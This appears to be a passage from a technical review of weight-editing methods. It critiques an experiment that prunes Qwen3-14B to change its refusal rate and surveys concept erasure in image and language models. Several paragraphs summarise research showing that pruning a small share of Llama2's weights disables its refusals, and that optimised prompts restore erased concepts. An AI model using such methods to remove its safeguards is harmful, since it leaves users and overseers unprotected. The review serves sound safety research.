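Similarities among the prompts could also make the standard errors larger. The four collections of harmful requests probably contain many that are alike, and a model tends to treat similar requests in the same way, so the 1,253 prompts may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 on three common tests. The questions in those tests were likely more closely related than these prompts, since they shared a text passage or were translations of each other. Still, a factor of 1.7 would bring the rise under the safety description to less than two standard errors, if the rates are treated as independent. Underestimates of this size may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by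 Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which corresponds to factors of 1.7 to 2.5.

The choice of rows adds variation that none of this covers. Pruning two random sets of 10,445 rows would also produce models with somewhat different refusal rates, and adding more prompts would only measure that difference more precisely. Whether 8.7 points is a lot depends on how much refusal varies between random sets. If the standard deviation between sets were 4 points, the gap would be only about 1.5 times the typical difference between two sets. If it were 1 point, the gap would be far outside what chance produces. Chen and colleagues include random pruning as a baseline but do not say how many random sets they drew.

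Pruning twenty random sets of rows would test this, preferably with rows drawn from the 50,000 candidates. Those rows would have passed the same first stage, so the comparison would isolate what D adds, whereas random rows from the whole model would show the effect of removing that many rows of any kind.

### The baselines

Chen and colleagues compared MetaEdit with five other ways of choosing the same number of rows.

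| Method | Examples of harmful or harmless requests | Basis for choosing rows |
|---|---|---|
| MetaEdit | None | Gradients of the description on the Reader |
| MetaEdit without the Reader | None | Gradients of the description on the original Qwen3-14B |
| SetDiff | 260 harmful and 260 harmless | Contrast between scores on the two sets |
| Wanda | 260 for each direction | Size of the weights and of their inputs |
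| ActSVD | 260 for each direction | Main directions of each layer's output |
| Random | None | Chance |

They report that most of the baselines either changed the refusal rate similarly for both directions or left it close to the original. Wanda and ActSVD also produced a lot of garbled text, while MetaEdit produced almost none on the harmful prompts.

MetaEdit without the Reader is the most informative of these. It uses the same descriptions and removes the same kind of unit from the same model, and the only intended difference is the model that supplies the gradients. It failed to separate the two directions, which fits the earlier concern about relying on an ordinary model's loss on such a sentence and suggests that the Reader's training helped.

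The comparison doesn't show what the Reader contributed. The Reader had practised describing updates, but it had also spent 2,800 steps learning to write thousands of sentences about habits. A stricter control would be a second Reader trained on the same sentences with the updates shuffled, so that no description matched the mounted update. If its gradients separated the two directions equally well, practice at writing such sentences would be enough. It is also unclear whether the version without the Reader selected its own 50,000 candidates or reused the Reader's. If it reused them, the comparison tested only the second stage.

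The baselines that use examples, SetDiff and ActSVD, are weaker than the published methods of the same names. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced those methods to study how easily pruning can disable refusal in Llama2 chat models. Wei, Huang and colleagues scored every weight on 420 harmful requests answered with refusals, and again on ordinary instructions. They then used set-difference selection, which removes weights that score high on the refusals but not on the ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-weight model made nearly all attacks succeed, while average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before pruning.

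The second set of examples made a large difference. When Wei and colleagues left it out and removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, the model again lost its safety, but average accuracy fell to about 35%. They suggest that the weights most important for refusing also matter for writing grammatical text. Wanda scores each weight by its absolute size multiplied by the size of its inputs over the examples, so a weight that is active during refusals gets a high score even if it is equally active in every other kind of response.

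ActSVD has the same weakness. It finds the few directions that account for most of a layer's outputs on the examples, and pruning deletes the part of the weight matrix that produces output in those directions. Wei and colleagues found that deleting only the top direction for refusal, out of 4,096, reduced average accuracy to 38%. When they deleted the top six but protected the 96 most important directions for ordinary instructions, accuracy stayed at 58%, and 71% of ordinary harmful requests succeeded.

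Chen and colleagues gave Wanda and ActSVD only one set of examples for each direction, either harmful or harmless, so the garbled text is roughly as expected from the earlier results. The garbling also distorts the comparison of refusal rates, because a garbled response counts as neither a refusal nor a non-refusal. If pruning garbled a fifth of responses at random, a refusal rate of 57.9% would drop to 46.3% even though the model had become no more likely to comply.

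SetDiff did receive both sets, but Chen and colleagues changed the method. Wei and colleagues removed single weights and scored them by gradients, which they had found slightly better than Wanda's scores. Chen and colleagues removed whole rows and scored them by activations. A selection that works for single weights may fail for rows, which mix weights with opposite effects. ActSVD is even harder to convert because each of its directions usually spreads across many rows, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they used directions to choose rows. Removing rows with every method makes the budgets equal, but the experiment then does not compare MetaEdit with the best available use of 520 examples.

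Another useful baseline would have been the unmodified model with the safety description in its system prompt. This also needs no examples, and it takes far less compute than training a Reader. Chen and colleagues include such a baseline in their experiments on mathematics and tool use, but not in this experiment.

The Llama2 results offer some support for the idea that removing weights can increase refusal. Wei and colleagues also pruned the weights with the *lowest* scores for refusal, which made the 7-billion-weight model slightly harder to attack by manipulating how it picks its next word, while random pruning weakened its safety. But this doesn't resolve the sign problem, because the scores were unsigned. Low scores identified weights with little influence on refusal, whereas MetaEdit removes rows with a large estimated influence on the description.

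### Harmless prompts and keyword labels

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it recognises them better or because it has become more reluctant to answer anything. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues included 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection designed to detect exaggerated caution, and 100 from JailbreakBench. However, they have no results on these prompts for the signed version of MetaEdit, so they did not measure over-refusal in the models their claim is based on.

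The most serious gap in the experiment is the lack of an over-refusal measurement. Pruning would be expected to increase over-refusal if it removed rows that support the part of the description about helping with harmless requests. The control sentence about over-refusal was meant to prevent this, but without a measurement we can't tell whether it did. The 350 prompts would be enough to detect a change as large as the one on harmful prompts. For example, a rise in over-refusal from 5% to 11% would be almost three standard errors.

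The near absence of garbled text is also weak evidence that the rest of the model is intact, because it shows only that the model still writes readable responses to harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues do not report how the models pruned for refusal performed on mathematics, factual questions or any other ordinary task.

Another problem is that the keyword labels depend on whether a response contains stock refusal phrases, not on whether it refuses. They may count a response as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then gives the requested instructions, and they may miss a refusal that steers the user towards something safer without a stock phrase. Pruning could therefore make stock phrases more common without making the model refuse more often. The net change is only about 78 of 1,253 responses, so a small shift in phrasing could account for much of it.

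The limit of 1,024 tokens could also affect the labels. Qwen3-14B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and if the reasoning reaches the limit, the label would depend on keywords in the unfinished reasoning because there is no answer to classify. Pruning that only shortened the reasoning could therefore change the measured refusal rate by letting more responses reach an answer. Chen and colleagues do not report how many responses reached the limit. People or a separate language model could largely settle both questions by reading the responses whose label changed, probably no more than a few hundred.

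Finally, all of these results come from one model, whose initial refusal rate of 57.9% was unusually convenient because it left plenty of room to rise or fall. If a model already refused 98% of harmful prompts, its refusal rate could rise by at most 2 points, far less than it did here under the safety description.

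## Editing Qwen3-14B toward a described way of working

Chen and colleagues also used the Reader's gradients to strengthen behaviour. They shifted 2,089 rows of Qwen3-14B, 0.1% of those eligible, rather than zeroing them. Each shift was in the direction that should make a description of the desired behaviour more likely. They made one edit for solving mathematics problems methodically and another for using software tools well. The mathematics edit changed the wording of the model's solutions, but its gain in accuracy was within noise. The tool-use edit raised the score on a standard test by almost three points, and most of the gain came from tasks that its description hardly covers.

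### Shifting rows instead of zeroing them

For each selected row r, the edit is

θ₀′[r] = θ₀[r] − α × g_b[r],

where θ₀[r] and g_b[r] are the original row and its gradient on the Reader, as before, and α is the strength, 0.35 in both edits. Suppose the earlier example row, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), has gradients of −0.3, −0.4 and 0.2 for the loss on a description. Its weights become 2.105, −0.86 and 0.43. To first order, the loss changes by −α times the sum of the squared gradients, which is −0.35 × 0.29, or about −0.1. All three weights contribute to this fall because each one moves against its own gradient, whereas zeroing the row would let some of their effects cancel.

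Since the shift already has the right direction for each weight, MetaEdit can choose rows by the size of their gradients alone. For tool use, a row's score is

s = P_target × [1 − max(P_no-change, P_random)],

where each P is again a percentile of gradient size. The pruning formula also had a control sentence about over-refusal, which this one omits. MetaEdit edits the 2,089 highest-scoring rows directly, without the second stage of selection used for pruning.

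For mathematics, Chen and colleagues added a bonus for rows linked to a second description, about organising work into sub-goals:

s = P_target × [1 − max(P_no-change, P_random)] × [1 + 0.5 × P_sub-goal].

A row with a target percentile of 0.95 and control percentiles of 0.30 and 0.35 scores 0.62 without the bonus. If its sub-goal percentile is 0.80, the bonus raises the score to 0.86. The second description affects only which rows are chosen, and the shift uses the gradient of the main description, which is about planning and checking.

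Chen and colleagues do not report how large the shifts are compared with the weights, so it is hard to judge how far to trust the linear estimate.

### Mathematics: more backtracking, similar accuracy

The mathematics description is of an update that made the model better at defining intermediate goals, deriving each step and "checking every result against the problem ...". Chen and colleagues compared this edit with the original model, with the original model given the description in its system prompt, and with an edit made from a vaguer description, "It would make me better at solving mathematical problems correctly." They rescaled this second edit to the same overall size as the first.

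The tests were GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (500 competition problems). Chen and colleagues also counted three kinds of phrase per 1,000 generated tokens.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Backtracking | Verification | Sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.77% | 82.8% | 0.327 | 0.563 | 5.390 |
| Description in the prompt | 94.84% | 82.6% | 0.350 | 0.704 | 5.740 |
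| Edit from the vague description | 94.24% | 82.8% | 0.508 | 0.583 | 5.667 |
| Edit from the specific description | 95.00% | 83.0% | 0.687 | 0.577 | 6.015 |

The specific edit has the highest accuracy on both tests, but it beats the original by only three problems on GSM8K and one on MATH-500. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single score. The standard error of a single score here is about 0.6 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH-500, so the gains of 0.23 and 0.2 points are both well under one standard error.

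The true standard error may be smaller, because an edited model resembles its original more than most pairs of models resemble each other. But the GSM8K gain would be unconvincing even in the most favourable case, where the edited model solved every problem the original did and three more. Three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. The tests also left little room for improvement, since the original failed only 69 problems on GSM8K and 86 on MATH-500.

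The change in phrasing is much larger. Backtracking phrases, which mark a return to an earlier step, became 2.1 times as frequent, while sub-goal phrases became 12% more frequent and verification phrases 2%. If the solutions averaged 1,000 tokens, the number of backtracking phrases across both tests would have risen from about 600 to about 1,250. That rise is too large to be chance, unless a few solutions that repeat the same phrase account for most of it. Shorter solutions cannot explain it either, because they would have raised all three rates by the same factor.

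This pattern fits the description poorly. The description mentions checking, yet the edit hardly changed the frequency of verification phrases, while putting the description in the prompt raised it by 25%. Backtracking phrases increased most, though the description does not mention backtracking. Chen and colleagues say that their specific descriptions name "revisiting earlier reasoning steps", so the sentence they print as representative may not be everything they used. They also do not list the phrases they counted, and a model that finds a mistake while checking a result might well express this in a backtracking phrase. But the vague description names no method, and its edit still produced half of the increase in backtracking, so at least some of the effect seems not to depend on the procedure described.

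The figures are evidence that the edit changed the style of the text. Chen and colleagues take the phrases as evidence that it also induced the intended reasoning process, but the figures do not establish this, because a model can write "wait" more often without finding more mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that small weight changes can work through such preferences for words. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left a model's weights unchanged and added a fixed random bonus or penalty to the score of every token it could write next. They made many such versions, kept those that did best on 200 examples of a task, and had them vote on each answer. On most reasoning tests, this worked as well as randomly changing all the weights and then selecting and voting in the same way.

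The result does not establish what the edit did, because MetaEdit's shift is not random and can affect token scores differently in different contexts. A direct test would be to raise the scores of words such as "wait" in the unedited model until backtracking reached 0.687 per 1,000 tokens, then compare how often each model's backtracking corrects a real mistake.

### Tool use on BFCL

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can use software functions. The model receives a user's request and a specification of the available functions. If the request is about tomorrow's weather in Oslo and there is a weather function, the model should call it with the right city and date. If the only function converts currencies, the model should not call anything. BFCL checks calls by parsing them into syntax trees, which allows harmless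 differences in formatting but still requires the correct data types (*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, 2026).

The tool-use description covers deciding whether a tool is needed, choosing the exact function, supplying valid arguments, asking about missing requirements and ordering calls correctly. The vague version mentions only being better at using the available tools to complete requests. The scoring weights in the table come from EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a documentation page for evaluation software, and reproduce all four of Chen and colleagues' Overall scores.

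| Part of the test | Weight | Original | Description in the prompt | Vague edit | Specific edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic: web search and memory | 40% | 15.93 | 17.22 | 19.44 | 22.30 |
| Multi-turn: longer conversations | 30% | 35.38 | 35.88 | 37.00 | 36.38 |
| Non-live: requests written by experts | 10% | 84.71 | 84.60 | 84.48 | 84.69 |
| Live: requests contributed by users | 10% | 81.35 | 82.61 | 82.31 | 81.94 |
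| Hallucination: making no call when no function fits | 10% | 80.99 | 83.72 | 81.30 | 81.07 |
| Overall | | 41.69 | 42.75 | 43.68 | 44.60 |

The specific edit has the best Overall score but leads in only one of the five parts, Agentic. The vague edit is better on multi-turn conversations, the prompt is better on live requests and hallucination, and the original model is marginally better on non-live requests. Agentic accounts for about 2.5 of the 2.9 points that the specific edit gained Overall, partly because it has the largest weight in that score.

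The gains are again in an unexpected place. The hallucination part tests whether the model can decide if a tool is needed, and there the edit gained 0.08 points, compared with 2.73 for the prompt. The live and non-live parts center on choosing the right function and filling in its arguments, and the edit gained 0.59 points on the live part and lost 0.02 on the non-live part. The description's phrase about ordering calls is relevant to web search, but nothing in the description concerns memory.

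Sampling noise is a less likely explanation here than in mathematics. By Wang's rule, the rise from 15.93% to 22.30% exceeds two standard errors if the score is based on about 130 or more equally weighted cases. The Agentic part probably has more than that, since Chen and colleagues ran 5,106 cases in 22 subsets, five of them Agentic.

However, the cases are not fully independent. EvalScope fills the memory before the memory questions begin, so a single failure to store something could spoil several answers. The web-search tasks also rely on an outside search service, and according to EvalScope, scores may drop to zero if the user's search credit runs out. Its example output implies that web search makes up half of the Agentic score, and therefore a fifth of the Overall score. Search results could differ between runs and change these scores in ways that no standard error covers. Repeating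 all four conditions several times, with the search results saved and reused, would remove this doubt.

The edit may also have made calls easier for the test software to read without improving the model's choice of tools. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found a large effect of this kind on GSM8K. They made thousands of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by adding random noise to its weights, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. Corrected formatting accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the final score, because the original model had found those answers but written them in a form the checker rejected. Newly solved problems accounted for another 12.3 points. Chen and colleagues could check for this by counting how many of the original model's failed calls were malformed and how many were well-formed but wrong.

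### What the vague edit controls for

Chen and colleagues made the two edits the same size, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes. The specific edit's lead therefore cannot be explained by a larger total change to the weights. The two edits may still disturb the model unequally, because changes of the same size can have very different effects in different rows. They also tested only one size, and a vague edit might work best at another.

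Chen and colleagues say that comparing edits of equal size isolates the effect of the target's specificity, but the descriptions differ in other ways. The specific ones are longer and begin with "The update made me", whereas the vague ones begin with "It would make me", which reads less like a report on a completed update. In mathematics, the specific edit also used the sub-goal description to select rows. A cleaner comparison would use several specific and several vague descriptions of similar length and form. On BFCL, the vague edit gained 1.99 points and the specific one 2.91, so specificity can account for at most about a third of the specific edit's gain.

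Neither table includes a random edit of equal size for comparison. Gan and Isola made 500 randomly changed versions of each of several Qwen2.5 models and counted how many did at least as well as the original on GSM8K. None did for the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion weights, but 64% did for the largest, which has 32 billion. They changed all the weights of an older model family, so the percentages do not apply directly to MetaEdit, but it would not be surprising for a random edit to a large model to gain three GSM8K problems.

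The small number of edited rows also doesn't show that MetaEdit found special ones. Dufour and colleagues confined their random changes to a single component of the first block of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, every component they tried gave at least 85% of the improvement from changing the whole model. Those improvements relied on selection and voting among 50 versions of the model, which MetaEdit does not use, but they show that the location of a change can matter little.

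The most informative control would keep the 2,089 selected rows but replace the shift in each with random noise of the same size. If these edits also raised the BFCL score, the improvement would not require the gradient's direction. Another good check would be to add the gradient instead of subtracting it, which should weaken the described behaviour. The tables also lack an edit made with gradients from the unmodified Qwen3-14B, the baseline that most strongly suggested that the Reader helped in the refusal experiment. Without it, the results on mathematics and tool use do not show that the Reader's training was necessary.

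A further check would be to run each edited model on the other's test, which requires no new edits. If the mathematics edit also raised the BFCL score by two or three points, the tool-use edit's improvement would have little to do with its description of tool use.

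## Erasing a concept by its name

MetaEdit needs only a sentence for each new behaviour, but it depends on a Reader trained on thousands of other behaviours. Since 2023, researchers have removed objects and artistic styles from image generators using little more than a name, such as "church" or "Van Gogh", without a specially trained reader.

### Training a model against its own predictions

Most of this work uses Stable Diffusion, an open diffusion model. To make an image, a diffusion model starts from random noise. At each of about 50 steps, it predicts the noise in the current image and removes some of it. The prompt influences these predictions through cross-attention layers, which pass information from the words to regions of the image.

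In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which trains a copy of the model towards a new prediction for the name c:

ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η [ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)].

Here x_t is the unfinished image at step t, θ is the copy's weights, and θ* is the original weights, which stay fixed. The term in brackets is the original model's prediction with the name minus its prediction without it. ESD subtracts η times this difference from the prediction without the name, which moves the target away from the concept. If one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it, the difference is 0.3, so the copy's target is −0.1 when η is 1 and −0.7 when η is 3.

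The copy generates the unfinished images itself when prompted with the name, so nobody has to collect pictures of churches. Training takes 1,000 steps, using one image per step. Although this method is fine-tuning rather than weight editing as defined here, it showed that a model's own response to a name can replace a set of examples.

Gandikota and colleagues trained two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and mostly affects prompts that contain the concept's name. ESD-u changes the other layers and removes the concept more generally. To test ESD-x, they asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence that an image was by the same artist as five real works. Real works by the artist averaged only 3.85, the original model's imitations 3.21, and imitations made after erasure 1.12.

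"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tested ESD-u on ten objects, removing one at a time and counting how often an image classifier recognised the object in 500 new images. Average recognition of the removed object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Results varied widely between objects. Removing "French horn" cut recognition of French horns from 99.6% to 0.4% and of the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. After "church" was removed, the classifier still recognised churches in 54.2% of images, because the model sometimes dropped the crosses but kept the buildings.

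### Redirecting the name with a formula

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) replaced the training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Stable Diffusion turns a name into a list of numbers, called its text vector, which two matrices in each cross-attention layer then multiply. One matrix determines which regions of the image the name affects, and the other determines what information it passes to them. The method, UCE, changes both matrices so that the erased name produces the output that a different phrase used to produce, such as "art" for an artist's name.

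Let c be the text vector of a name to erase and v* the original output for its replacement. Let p be the vector of a name to preserve. UCE looks for the matrix W that brings Wc close to v* and keeps Wp close to its old value, minimising the sum of the squared errors. The solution is

W = (Σ v*cᵀ + Σ W_old p pᵀ) (Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹,

where the sums with c run over the erased names and those with p over the preserved ones.

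A two-dimensional example shows what the formula does. Suppose "Van Gogh" has the vector (1, 0), "art" has (0, 1) and "Monet" has (1, 1), and the old matrix leaves every vector unchanged. The editor wants to redirect "Van Gogh" to "art" and preserve "Monet". With semicolons separating the rows of each matrix, the calculation is:

- First bracket: [0 0; 1 0] + [1 1; 1 1] = [1 1; 2 1]
- Second bracket: [1 0; 0 0] + [1 1; 1 1] = [2 1; 1 1], whose inverse is [1 −1; −1 2]
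- New matrix: [1 1; 2 1] × [1 −1; −1 2] = [0 1; 1 0]

The new matrix swaps the two coordinates. "Van Gogh" now produces (0, 1), the old output for "art", and "Monet" still produces (1, 1). However, "art" now produces (1, 0), the old output for "Van Gogh". The edit moved the style to a different word because "art" was not on the list of names to preserve.

Adding "art" to that list creates a conflict, because no matrix can satisfy all three requirements. The formula then gives [⅓ ⅓; ⅔ ⅔], and each of the three outputs misses its target by a third in both coordinates. Real text vectors have hundreds of coordinates, so such conflicts are less severe, but they grow with the number of edits. *SPEED* (2025) argues that, in closed-form erasure generally, the errors on preserved concepts have a lower bound above zero and accumulate as more names are erased.

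Gandikota and colleagues found such a limit when they erased some of 1,000 artists from a model and preserved the rest. They measured image quality with FID, which compares generated images with real photographs; lower scores are better. FID was 14.5 for the original model, 15.1 with 100 artists erased and 72.4 with 500 erased.

Later work has changed parts of the formula. The second bracket has no inverse unless the listed vectors span the whole space, which a single name never does. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a version with an added term that guarantees an inverse and helps preserve other concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that the same neutral replacement is not best for every erased concept.

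### Pruning weights that respond to the name

In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) removed concepts by setting weights to zero in the feed-forward layers, which process the image after cross-attention has added information from the prompt. The units they call "skilled neurons" are actually single weights in a layer's second matrix.

ConceptPrune runs the model on pairs of prompts with and without the concept's name, such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat". It computes each weight's Wanda score (weight size times input size) once for each set of prompts. A weight qualifies if its score on the prompts with the name is in the top k% of its row and higher than its score on the prompts without the name. The method repeats this for roughly the first ten of 50 denoising steps and zeroes every weight that qualified at any of them.

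Both scores contain the same weight, so the second condition depends only on whether the intermediate unit feeding that weight is more active when the prompt contains the name. Because Wanda is unsigned, the selection can include weights that work against the concept. The prompts are arguably task-specific data because they draw out the concept, but anyone can produce them from the name and a list of everyday objects.

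The zeroed weights made up less than 3% of the eligible weights and about 0.12% of the whole model. The table compares the results on the ten objects with those of the earlier methods. The ConceptPrune figures come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the ESD figures from version 1.4.

| Method | What it changes | Recognition of the erased object | Recognition of the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 78.2% | 78.2% |
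| ESD-u | All layers except cross-attention, by training | 12.6% | 63.2% |
| UCE | Two matrices in each cross-attention layer | 2.6% | 79.8% |
| ConceptPrune | Under 3% of the weights in the second feed-forward matrices | 1.8% | About 80% |

For five famous painters, ConceptPrune reduced a standard measure of similarity between images and prompts from 42.1 to 26.9, while UCE reduced it to 32.8. ConceptPrune degraded other images slightly more, with an FID of 16.9 against 15.7 for UCE. It also affected concepts closely related to the target. For example, erasing "English springer" removed a few other dog breeds. The main results compare ConceptPrune with other erasure methods but not with random pruning.

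They also tested removing nudity on 4,703 prompts, many of which do not ask for it explicitly. The original model produced nudity for 796 prompts and the pruned model for 47, a reduction of 94%. They report an 86% reduction for UCE, but UCE's own paper reports 49% on the same collection of prompts, so percentages for nudity are comparable only within a paper.

### Whether the concept is gone

A model that no longer draws a church on request may have lost the ability, or it may only respond differently to the word "church". The first ESD paper claimed that users could not circumvent the erasure even if they had the weights. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) tested such claims by using seven methods to remove ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then measuring how often a classifier still found the concept under different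 conditions.

Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the concept less likely. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model to resist them.

| Condition | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Gradient ascent | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with the name | 4.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Text input optimised to bring the concept back | 71.2% | 65.9% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 6.3% |
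| Image begun by the original model | 62.1% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Extra random noise during generation | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Unrelated concepts, ordinary prompts | 75.0% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 52.2% | 52.8% |

The high figures for UCE and ESD-x make sense because both methods change only the layers that take in the prompt. The layers that turn the prompt information into an image keep their original weights, so a different input can still produce the concept. In the two-dimensional example, another word could likewise still produce the output for "Van Gogh".

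Recovering a concept with an optimised input does not alone prove that the model retained it, because the input could in principle introduce the concept. Researchers use similar methods to teach image generators new subjects from a few pictures. Running the same search on a model that had never seen the concept would be a useful control. The noise results are stronger evidence that the knowledge remained, because that test adds no information about the concept. However, Lu and colleagues kept the best match from several attempts, so their rate is higher than it would be for a typical image.

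Low recovery may also come partly from general damage, since a model that draws everything worse will draw the erased concept worse too. Gradient ascent and STEREO resisted recovery best, but they reduced recognition of unrelated concepts to about 52%. To estimate how much of their resistance, if any, comes from general damage, researchers could damage a model equally without targeting the concept and repeat the tests.

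The results also depend on the type of search. RECE, a closed-form method that repeatedly removes inputs that can bring the concept back, had a recovery rate of 7.2% under one search and 58.2% under another. For UCE, the rates were 26.8% and 71.2%. A method can therefore seem to have erased a concept when the search is poorly suited to finding what remains of it.

In another test, the models filled in a missing part of an image that showed the concept. The classifier recognised the concept in over 60% of the results for every method, including gradient ascent. But it judged the whole image, including the part that the model had not drawn, so this figure is weak evidence of what the edited models could still produce.

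Lu and colleagues did not test ConceptPrune. In Chavhan and colleagues' own tests, adversarial prompts recovered Van Gogh's style in 2% of attempts on ConceptPrune and 94% on UCE, and recovered nudity in 65% and 93%. Pruning layers beyond cross-attention may explain the improvement, because rewording the prompt does not restore the zeroed weights. Much of the nudity concept still survived, given the 65% success rate. UCE's weaknesses still matter for recent work because *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes it as a baseline.

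### Removing a concept from a language model

Language models pose an additional problem because a concept such as Harry Potter covers many separate facts. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) tried to remove all knowledge of a concept with PISCES, a method that edits the feed-forward layers.

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the output, multiplied by the neuron's activity. One vector often mixes several concepts, so deleting it whole could remove unrelated knowledge. PISCES splits it up with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express a layer's outputs as combinations of many simpler directions, called features. The edit has four steps:

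1. Multiply each feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next word. This gives a score for every word in the vocabulary.
2. Keep the features whose highest or lowest scores belong to words about the concept. For Greek culture, one such feature favours "Greek", "Greeks" and "Greece".
3. Find the neurons whose vectors contain a lot of these features, relative to the neuron that contains the most.
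4. Give the features a strong negative value in those vectors, then convert the vectors back into weights.

The fourth step goes beyond pruning because it pushes the output away from the concept. If a feature's largest value in any neuron is 5 and the chosen strength is 10, the new value is −50, whereas pruning would set it to 0. PISCES reverses the sign where a feature or neuron works against the concept, since a negative value there would strengthen the concept.

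This method needs more than a concept's name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took candidate words from the concept's Wikipedia article, chose two to five of them by hand, and used a program to add similar words. They also inspected the selected features by hand. For each concept, they tried 100 combinations of settings on a separate set of validation questions, which are task-specific data. The method also requires a sparse autoencoder for every edited layer. Training one takes a lot of compute, but it can be reused for any number of concepts.

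They tested 11 concepts on two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 questions about each concept. For each model, the table compares PISCES with the fine-tuning method that came closest to it in removing the concepts. All figures are percentages of the original model's score.

| Test | Gemma, PISCES | Gemma, ELM | Llama, PISCES | Llama, RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the concept | 14.3 | 15.0 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
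| Questions about related subjects | 84.1 | 53.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
| General knowledge | 97.2 | 89.3 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Questions about the concept after further training | 51.5 | 85.4 | 65.4 | 93.2 |

For Harry Potter, the related subjects might be *The Lord of the Rings* or Marvel. PISCES preserved knowledge of related subjects much better than ELM did in Gemma, but its lead over RMU in Llama was well within the margin of error. PISCES still removed roughly an eighth to a sixth of this knowledge.

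To test whether the knowledge was gone (last row), Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained the edited models further on text about the concept, after filtering out sentences that might contain the answers. If the filter worked, most of the recovered answers probably came from knowledge still in the weights. PISCES allowed less recovery than the fine-tuning methods, but Llama still went from 7.7% to 65.4% of its original score. In Gemma, PISCES was not clearly the most resistant method. MEMIT, an older method for editing individual facts, ended at 52.1%, though it had reduced related knowledge to 38%.

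PISCES works better when the autoencoder has features that match the concept. It did best on concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse on uranium, which had none. Across the 11 concepts in Gemma, accuracy on the concept tended to be lower when the features matched it better (correlation −0.72). Concepts that required more features tended to lose more general knowledge, probably because each edit introduces a small error when the vector is converted back into weights.

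### Why a name may not be enough for flattery

Researchers can erase a concept from an image generator by its name because training on captioned pictures has linked the name to the concept. When the prompt contains "Van Gogh", the model produces his style, so researchers can observe the concept without collecting examples. ESD uses the change the name causes in the model's predictions, UCE redirects the word's vector, and ConceptPrune looks for units that the name makes more active.

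The link is less clear for a disposition such as flattery. A language model prompted with the word "flattery" will probably write about flattery rather than flatter the user, and flattering answers rarely contain the word. Redirecting the word's vector might therefore damage the model's definition of flattery without changing the behaviour. PISCES would face a similar difficulty because it selects features by the words they make more likely. Features for "flattery" and "compliment" may concern only the topic, while a feature for "brilliant" may be needed just as much for deserved praise.

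Some concepts in image generators behave a little like dispositions, because they appear without being named in the prompt. Prompts often produce nudity without mentioning it, so Gandikota and colleagues chose ESD-u to erase it. In UCE's own tests, redirecting the word "nudity" reduced images containing nudity by 49%, while ESD-u reduced them by 64%.

Image models tend to draw certain professions as male or female. Chavhan and colleagues found weights that responded more to prompts such as "a man" than to "a woman", and vice versa. Pruning one group or the other reversed the gender shown for 35 professions in 87% of cases on average, though sometimes the person disappeared from the image. Weights found using a concept's name can also affect images whose prompts do not contain that name.

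A similar approach might work for flattery, since many language models can flatter on request. Researchers could compare a model's activity on ordinary questions with and without an instruction to flatter, then prune the weights that respond to the instruction. This would need only the name of the behaviour and some general questions. However, the comparison might select weights used for following instructions in general, and unrequested flattery may depend on different weights from flattery on request. Researchers would therefore need to test whether pruning reduces unrequested flattery without also reducing deserved praise.

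## Pruning with general text only

Every method described so far starts from a target behaviour, even if it is specified only by name. Compression has no such target, but it often changes behaviour anyway. In one recent experiment, removing the parts of language models that were not needed to predict ordinary text also stopped the models from reciting most of the training passages they had memorised.

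### Finding redundant attention heads

An attention sublayer contains many heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much to draw on every earlier token and passes on a mixture of their information. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) looked for heads that three models could do without. The models were GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 1,200 heads, and two Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights and 1,024 heads each.

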